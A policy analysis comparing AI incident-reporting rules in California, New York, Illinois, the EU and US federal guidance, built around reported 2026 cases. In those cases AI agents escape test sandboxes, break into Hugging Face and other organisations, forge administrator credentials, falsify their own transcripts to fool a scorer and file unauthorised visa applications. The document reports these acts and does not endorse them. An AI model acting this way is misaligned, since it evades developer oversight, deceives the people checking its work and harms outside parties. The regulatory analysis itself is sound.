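A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

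The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law requires the state's form to cover only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas NHTSA requires carmakers to update theirs.

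Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal as the companies (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

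The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

A $1 million fine is too small to matter much. If an incident has a 50% chance of becoming public anyway, a company that cares only about money will report it only if reporting costs less than $1 million. If the chance is 90%, that threshold rises to $9 million. NHTSA's maximum fine for a related series of violations is more than a hundred times larger than the $1 million fine.

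SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES inspect a developer or demand its logs, and it doesn't require developers to monitor their tests or preserve records of an incident. Because the 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, a company that monitors less has to file fewer reports, a weakness the law shares with NHTSA's crash order.

### The tests that depend on harm

All four definitions require a frontier model, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's internal model was one. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't state how much computing power it used for training. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported in 2025 that SB 53 would cover five companies, including OpenAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and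 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

Even if the model qualifies, the incident does not meet the first definition. The agents took over a research cluster, but OpenAI's account does not describe them stealing or altering any model's weights, and there is no report of an injury.

The agents' conduct fits the second definition well, since they carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was too small to meet it. OpenAI found that the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The law does not count a fall in either company's value toward that amount.

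The third definition, loss of control, comes closest to what most people would say happened, but the law doesn't define the phrase. When asked about it at the hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said it had technical and legal meanings, and that he could not yet classify the incident. Even if the incident was a loss of control, it would not meet this definition, which also requires death or bodily injury.

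Under the third definition, a loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it had to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but that threshold belongs to the second definition. If the agents had broken into a hospital's systems and a patient had been harmed as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the state.

### The clause on deceiving the developer

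The fourth definition is the only one that requires no actual harm, and the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report.

| What the clause requires | Did the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| A frontier model | Unclear |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Arguably |
| An attempt to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Yes |
| No evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Probably |
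| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

The agents clearly subverted OpenAI's controls. Getting past a control isn't necessarily deceptive, but some of what the agents did was closer to deception. On 13 July, some agents forged administrator credentials for an internal service, and others falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 20% of the agents that the reviewers studied showed a clear interest in such tampering.

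In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about tampering wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents weren't trying to deceive the company. That is a fair point about motive, but the scorer was part of OpenAI's test, and a falsified transcript misleads anyone at the company who later reads it, whatever the agent intended.

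The exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth definition, and it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. This is narrower than some press coverage suggested, including KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can break into a particular program in a particular way. It wasn't designed to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI, and the agents' instructions said that they would fail if they used any other method.

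A test from April 2026 is a better example of what the exception might cover. KQED reports that a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed computer system and then get in touch, and it did. Escape was the purpose of that test. OpenAI's agents had also begun leaving each other messages during training in May, so at least some of their earlier behaviour happened outside an evaluation.

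The hardest condition to judge is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control, which suggests an increased risk. But the company also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, and it had never planned to release the main model. The law doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, so a developer could defend either answer.

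The developer also decides first whether an incident qualifies, and Cal OES may never hear of one that the company chooses not to report. The form makes reporting unattractive because a company that files under this clause has to give its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, which means stating in writing that its model showed an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The FDA lets a drug company deny that its report is an admission, but SB 53 has no such provision.

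The case for reporting was strong enough that a cautious developer would have filed a report. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, the deadline was 4 August. If the earlier behaviour also qualified, and a team noticing it in late May counted as discovery, the deadline was in mid-June, about a month before the break-in.

### What officials told the Legislature

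At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's homeland security division, whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow didn't answer yes or no. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He also told legislators that the state knew about the recent incidents from voluntary public disclosures, not from legally required reports.

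Neither mentioned the clause on deception in that exchange. Snow also spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the reviewers published their reports, which contain much of the evidence relevant to that clause. His conclusion may still be right, but it would be more convincing if Cal OES had explained how it applied each definition and whether it reconsidered after 26 August.

The law had been in force for seven months, yet Cal OES was still writing procedures for handling reports. Snow said the agency had briefed frontier developers on their duties after the incidents. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state was getting enough information, he replied that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

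Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53. She was surely right about this incident, since OpenAI published 37 pages and the state's form requires only a few lines. But OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had revealed the break-in, so silence would have been risky. A company whose agents misbehave without breaking into anyone else's systems has much less reason to disclose the incident.

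Kyla Guru of Anthropic raised another weakness, questioning whether the law's threshold for computing power was still in the right place. Anthropic had found that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and one of those models was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, even if people die.

### How the definition shrank

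An earlier version of the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July hearing, describes that version's much broader definitions. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists what legislators later removed.

| | Before the September 2025 amendments | As signed |
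|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
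| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to Cal OES |

Under the earlier wording, any financial damage to Hugging Face would have made the loss of control reportable. The deception clause would also have been much easier to apply, because nobody would have had to judge catastrophic risk. The only change that widened the definition was the lower casualty threshold, which makes no difference to an incident in which nobody is hurt.

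The amendments appeared on 5 September 2025. The committee reheard the bill on 11 September and allowed each side two witnesses, who had two minutes each (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). Both houses had passed it by 13 September. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested the changes, State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall many of the details, and a spokesperson said his office was unable to answer.

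Business groups had argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. This objection is weak, because the report can be very short and the company can amend it. The groups also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise them. That request has more merit when the violation is a missing web page than when it is an incident the company has not disclosed.

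A better argument for a narrow definition is that a small state office could be overwhelmed by reports of minor security lapses, much as one NHTSA employee had to screen 330 complaints a day. A Cal OES spokesperson similarly told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. But legislators could have excluded minor lapses without making the theft of a model reportable only if it causes physical injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out to the Public Press that whoever fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away. A report filed after someone is hurt will be of little use in preventing the injury.

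Part of the wider definition remains in the same Act's whistleblower section, which has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, the theft of weights counts if it causes property damage. The definition helps determine which employees the section protects, but it doesn't affect what a developer must report.

Wiener had proposed a stronger law the year before, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident, though he has an interest in saying so. An annual audit could easily have missed events that developed over eight weeks, though an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring software didn't cover its riskiest tests.

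### The investigation and calls for a stronger law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, according to Mission Local. Even if no incident report was due, he may be able to act under another part of SB 53. The law requires OpenAI to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight, and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for not following it. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific commitment, and to do that he would need to know what its staff did in May and June, which the outside reviewers had agreed not to investigate.

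OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the incident they have called for SB 53 to be stronger. At the August hearing, Lindsay endorsed rules that require developers to report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. That is welcome, but a general endorsement is easy to give until someone proposes a definition of such incidents that would have covered July's events.

Newsom's office responded to criticism by saying that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve. This is only partly true. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the Legislature can change.

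### Other incidents in 2026

Several other incidents became public in 2026. The table leaves aside rules outside California.

| Incident | Who found or revealed it | Time until the public knew | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its agents | About 5 days for the break-in and 10 for OpenAI's role | No, according to Cal OES |
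| Another unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on the coding site GitHub | OpenAI | Unclear; disclosed on 20 July | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters | Roughly three months or more | No, according to Mission Local |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic | Unclear; disclosed by 10 August | No, according to Mission Local |
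| Meta's AI enters an outside organisation's systems | Meta disclosed it | Unclear; disclosed by 10 August | No, according to Mission Local |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications on a live government website | Anthropic disclosed it | Unclear; disclosed in October | Probably not |

The German case shows the limits of relying on companies to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI had published a long account of what its agents did from May to July, but the public learned about the website from journalists. In July, KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had no similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one within three weeks.

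Anthropic's three intrusions were less alarming than OpenAI's in one respect, because the models did not break out of anything. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The models entered real organisations whose names were very similar to those of the fictional targets. The deception clause would hardly apply, since the models did not evade any controls. But the affected organisations would probably not care whether an intrusion resulted from a model breaking out or a contractor's mistake.

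Guru told the hearing that Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 test logs. That is roughly one intrusion per 47,000 logs. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic's rate is accurate only if the search found every intrusion, and most of the tests may have had no internet connection to misuse.

Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had disclosed the breach publicly. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with Cal OES, it would still have complied with SB 53, and Anthropic might never have searched. The state's first annual summary is not due until 2027, and it won't name the companies. Under Cal OES's reading of the law, the summary doesn't have to mention Hugging Face either.

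## How other AI rules would treat the same incident

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Other governments' rules might lead to a different answer, and applying each one to the same facts is the easiest way to compare them.

In March 2027, a large AI developer is measuring how well an unreleased model can hack. On 1 March, one of the model's agents leaves the test environment without being told to. It enters the live systems of a software company with customers in the US and Europe and reads some of those customers' records. The software company spends $200,000 cleaning up, and nobody is injured. The developer's monitoring software flags the agent on 4 March. An engineer reads the logs at noon on 9 March and realises what happened, and a safety committee confirms it at noon on 12 March. The model took more than 10^26 operations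 to train and the developer earns well over $500 million a year, so the developer meets the size thresholds in all the rules below.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in either state, compared with 15 days in California.

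The shorter deadline would probably make no difference here, because the developer would have nothing to report. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, reproduced by Public.Law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. The agent did not steal model weights or injure anyone, and $200,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold. The clause on deceiving the developer does not apply either, because finding a way out is not in itself deception.

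If the agent had also deleted its own log entries, the developer would have to decide whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", the same awkward judgment OpenAI faced. Officials in New York and Illinois don't have to follow California's reading of that phrase. A developer could therefore owe a report in one state but not in another for the same incident, so a cautious lawyer would file in all three.

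If the deletion made the incident reportable, the deadline would depend on the state. In Illinois, the developer has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The engineer knew enough at noon on 9 March, so the report would be due at noon on 12 March. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, allows 72 hours from that point "or" from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, without specifying which applies. A developer running late would prefer the second, which would move the deadline to 15 March, or later if the committee took longer to decide. California's deadline would be 24 March. An alert that nobody has read doesn't clearly start the reporting period in any of the three states.

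In New York, developers will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office opened its online portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). It can share a report with other government bodies and must consider sending it to the attorney general. In Illinois, developers must send their reports to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The report therefore reaches the only official who can sue over it, though this may also make developers' lawyers more guarded about what it includes. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will produce only anonymised annual summaries, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

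The software company could report the intrusion itself, because both states must give the public a way to file reports. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. That seems the wrong place to save effort, since the victim may notice an intrusion first, as Hugging Face did.

Large developers must also, normally every three months, send both states a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The March intrusion might appear in one of these summaries, but the developer would not have to mention it.

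### Logs, audits and false reports

Neither state's law expressly lets the officials who receive a report demand the logs behind it. An attorney general can use ordinary powers of investigation, but only with a reason to suspect a violation.

New York's office may be able to go further without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* authorises the office to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information gathered after a critical safety incident. It could probably use this power to require a follow-up report on an incident's cause. It might also try to require reports of intrusions like the one in March, though developers would argue that an office cannot widen a definition that legislators chose to keep narrow.

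Illinois relies more on auditors. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, which could include test logs. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. It must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

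These audits may not reveal whether a developer reports its incidents. The Act requires auditors to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published method for identifying incidents, and might come across the March intrusion that way, but would not have to confirm that the developer had reported everything it should. Legislators may have intended audits to cover reporting too, because the Act elsewhere lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules only if those rules require audits of incident reporting.

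False reports are hard to punish under either law. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, but excuse reasonable statements made in good faith (for New York, see *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* on Public.Law). If the developer reported that its agent had read ten customer records when it had read ten thousand, it could argue that the number had no bearing on catastrophic risk. The attorney general could reply that both laws require a "compliant document" and a false report isn't one. General laws against false filings might also apply.

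Both states cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are very small amounts for a frontier developer. Only large developers face the penalty (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* contains New York's version).

### The European Union

The EU AI Act is more likely to cover the March intrusion. Its reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

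The developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the developer would reply that its test reached the real world only by accident. The argument would be weaker if the model was a new version of one already on the market in Europe, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle.

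The developer could also argue that the incident wasn't serious. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A $200,000 clean-up probably doesn't count as serious harm to property. But data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agent read customers' records, so the intrusion could qualify as a breach of those laws. The New York and Illinois definitions have no similar provision for fundamental rights.

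The EU's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, makes the duty clearer. Signatories must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Counting from 9 March, the developer would have until 14 March. It would have fifteen days if the intrusion counted only as a breach of fundamental rights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. Developers that have not signed must still report without undue delay, but have no fixed deadline.

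The Code also requires much more information than the American states do. The first report can be brief, but a signatory must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. It must gather information including the chain of events, the root cause and data on near misses that may be connected, and keep the records for at least five years. These requirements would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the agents' messages while rebuilding a service.

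The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer, which should include test logs if the office needs them to assess compliance. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code. A developer that responds with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the American states' maximum for a first violation.

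The AI Office gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, but this does not prove that it thought it had to, because the regulator's upcoming powers gave it good reason to be forthcoming anyway.

If the incident had been reported only to EU officials, other developers might have learned nothing from it. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. According to GovAI, EU rules also don't require an outside investigation of an incident or routine sharing of its lessons across the industry.

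### The federal definition of a control incident

The definition that best fits the March intrusion comes from voluntary American guidance. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

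The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit. The actions can occur during development, testing or ordinary use, and count even if they affect nobody outside the company. An agent that leaves its test environment and enters another company's systems clearly meets this definition, and the developer could recognize that without estimating catastrophic risk.

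"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a hacker had tricked the agent into leaving by hiding instructions in a web page, the guidance would not treat the result primarily as a control incident. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is a computer system or its data. The March intrusion is both, but an agent that makes payments or moves machinery without permission could cause a control incident without hacking anything.

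In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. The incident looks like a control incident, but probably not a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped much, because it would have started only when Anthropic detected the tip in late September.

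The guidance also defines near misses, which the state laws leave out. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the March agent had found a route to the internet and a monitored gateway had blocked it at the last moment, the event would have counted as a near miss.

Developers could still count control incidents very differently, because the agencies do not define "significant" and leave a common severity scale to future work. For now, they ask each developer to set its own criteria and scoring. Some cases would be debatable even with a common scale. For example, Anthropic's models entered real organisations whose names resembled those of fictional targets. The models were following instructions to attack, but those organisations were not the intended targets. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management*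 (2026) lists incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

The practices cover much of what a good reporting law would require. They recommend that developers collect and keep evidence, contact affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that they call for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the guidance also encourages companies to use independent outside auditors and warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor a model under test.

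That warning applies to common practice. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests because the volume of data is so large. Many researchers at these companies think that hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. If this guess is even roughly right, the public has heard about only a small fraction of them.

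State law could make the October practices binding on some developers. New York and Illinois let a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that opts in but fails to meet the federal standard violates state law. If New York designated the practices, a developer that opted in might have to report control incidents. But few companies would volunteer for a broader duty unless they valued having a single procedure. Illinois probably could not designate the practices as they stand, because it accepts only federal standards that require outside audits.

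### The White House's demand

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents a week before the voluntary practices appeared. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the demand in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. It later warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

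The developer in the March example would be wise to report the incident to the task force, but it probably has no legal duty to. A White House statement is neither a statute nor a regulation, and the task force has not publicly identified a law that lets it compel reports. If officials turn the demand into a standard form for ten or more companies, they may also need an approval number like the one NHTSA's crash order depends on. Many AI companies will probably comply anyway, because the government can pressure them in other ways.

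Anthropic's visa applications prompted the demand. Aydogan reports that the model submitted one in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. That was about five months after the first application. Whether Anthropic disclosed the applications "immediately" depends on when its staff found out. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, is designing the process companies will use to report.

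Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the report was voluntary. Federal law would therefore punish the developer for lying to officials about the March intrusion but probably not for keeping quiet, so a company with something embarrassing to hide would be safest not reporting at all.

Companies' own promises offered little more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from an organisation that grades AI companies on safety, found no information on an Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents. It did find that Anthropic had committed to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those at the company's second-lowest safety level. This commitment depends on the protections a model needs, so the March intrusion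 would not trigger it by itself.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is already using compulsory powers. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

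The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. If those organisations include the evaluators who studied the Hugging Face break-in, the agency could obtain evidence that OpenAI redacted from the published review.

OpenAI responded that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The company was pitching its shares to investors that day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. No charges or settlement appeared to have followed by early December.

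The FTC could demand the logs of the March test, written answers and sworn testimony. The developer could ask the agency to narrow the demand, and if the developer refused to comply, the FTC would have to go to court to enforce it. The material would be exempt from public records requests. But the FTC can make such a demand only when investigating a possible unfair or deceptive practice, and the victim of this intrusion was another business that may never have bought anything from the developer. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had told its customers that its tests were securely contained. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, note that the agency can pursue companies that conceal known security weaknesses or make inaccurate claims about safeguards.

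The FTC also has to know that something has gone wrong before it can investigate. If neither the developer nor the software company disclosed the March intrusion, the agency would have no reason to ask about it.

The FTC may be able to avoid this problem. A separate part of its statute lets it require annual or special reports from companies "by general or special orders". NHTSA created its standing crash order under almost identical words, without a new law. The FTC has mostly used this power for one-off studies of an industry, and developers would surely challenge a permanent incident-reporting order in court. Still, the power is probably the closest thing the federal government has to an existing authority to collect AI incident data.

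### Duties that fall on the victim

Some general laws would cover the March intrusion, but they would mostly bind the software company. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it fits the software company better than the developer whose agent did the hacking. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, so the software company could have to send notices across the country, while the developer would not have to send any.

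Congress is considering bills that would change this. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and would probably cover the March agent. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

The table applies each rule to the March intrusion. The New York and Illinois deadlines assume that the agent deleted its log entries and that the deletion made the incident reportable.

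| Rule | Must the developer report? | To whom, and by when | Who can read the report | Can officials demand logs? | Maximum penalty for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2027 | Probably not | Department of Financial Services; noon on 12 or 15 March | Government bodies | Not under the reporting rule | $1 million, then $3 million, if the law covers the falsehood |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not | Emergency management agency and attorney general; noon on 12 March | Government bodies | Not under the reporting rule, but auditors may see them from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million, if the law covers the falsehood |
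| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguably yes | AI Office; 14 March for a company that has signed the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal voluntary practices | No, though it is a control incident | Federal agencies; no binding deadline | Not fixed by law | No | Five years in prison for a knowing lie |
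| White House demand | Probably not, despite the wording | Federal officials; "immediately" | Not specified | No | Five years in prison for a knowing lie |
| FTC investigation | Only in answer to a demand | FTC; the date set in the demand | FTC staff, with no access through public records requests | Yes | Five years in prison for a knowing lie |

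## How firms' responses compare across the cases

The developer in the March example has options besides reporting the intrusion or hiding it. It could have lobbied years earlier for a definition that excluded such events. Now it could decide that its agent deceived nobody, give the safety committee another two weeks, or file a very short report and claim that most of it is confidential. Firms in the earlier cases did something very similar to each of these, usually without lying outright.

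### From lobbying to disclosure

A firm can avoid reporting incidents most easily by lobbying before the law passes. California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Regulators can't fine a firm for lobbying, and the firm doesn't have to report events that the law's definition excludes. Late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects if they speak up, according to Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The state will therefore receive fewer reports and is less likely to hear about the excluded events from insiders.

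After a law passes, firms argue about its wording, as Honda did over "received" and Facebook did over its complaint channels. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, which had written the framework, disagreed with the group about what it meant.

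A firm can easily delay reporting when the reporting period starts with its own decision that a defect exists, and GM's five-day period began about ten years late for this reason. Firms can also file on time but omit information. Tesla's redacted narratives and Cruise's incomplete ones both kept facts from the public, but readers could see that Tesla had withheld something, while Cruise's reports looked complete.

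X has mostly fought in court. It blocked the most demanding part of California's law, lost in Australia and is still challenging its EU fine. Lawsuits can give a firm years of delay, but they happen in public and end with a ruling on what the law means, so they probably mislead regulators less than the quieter responses do.

Voluntary disclosure can tell the public a great deal, as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in did, but the firm decides what to disclose. When two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, it refused to answer, according to one of them, Pat Ryan (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*). The EU's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*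 (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

In the table, the delay is the best available estimate of how long it took the regulator or the public to get the missing information.

| Case | Main response | How it came to light | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's ignition switch | Did not treat the fault as a safety defect, then kept quiet | An expert for a plaintiff's lawyer compared two switches | About 10 years | $35 million fine, $900 million forfeiture |
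| Honda's injury claims | Narrow reading, faulty database | NHTSA staff compared two lists | Up to 11 years | $70 million |
| Tesla's crash reports | Late filing, broad confidentiality claims | NHTSA noticed the dates in Tesla's reports | Several months or more | None so far |
| Cruise's crash | Told part of the truth | Another agency told California's DMV | 11 days until the DMV had the full video | $2.1 million, loss of permits |
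| Novo Nordisk's side effects | Let staff reject valid cases | FDA inspectors | 58 days in one case | Warning letter |
| Roche's insurance records | Left them unassessed | Roche told visiting inspectors | Unclear | None |
| Clinical trial results | Posted late or never | Public registry | Over 8 years for some trials | None |
| Device malfunctions | Used a legal exemption | Journalists | About 20 years | None |
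| Facebook in Germany | Counted one complaint channel | Its figures looked odd beside its rivals' | About a year until the fine | €2 million |
| X in Australia | Left answers blank, then went to court | The regulator read the answers | 38 days | A$650,000 |
| X and EU researchers | Obstructed access, then went to court | Researchers and the European Commission | At least 27 months | €40 million, under challenge |
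| Meta's advertising archive | Deleted what regulators were likely to find | Reuters obtained internal documents | Unclear | None |
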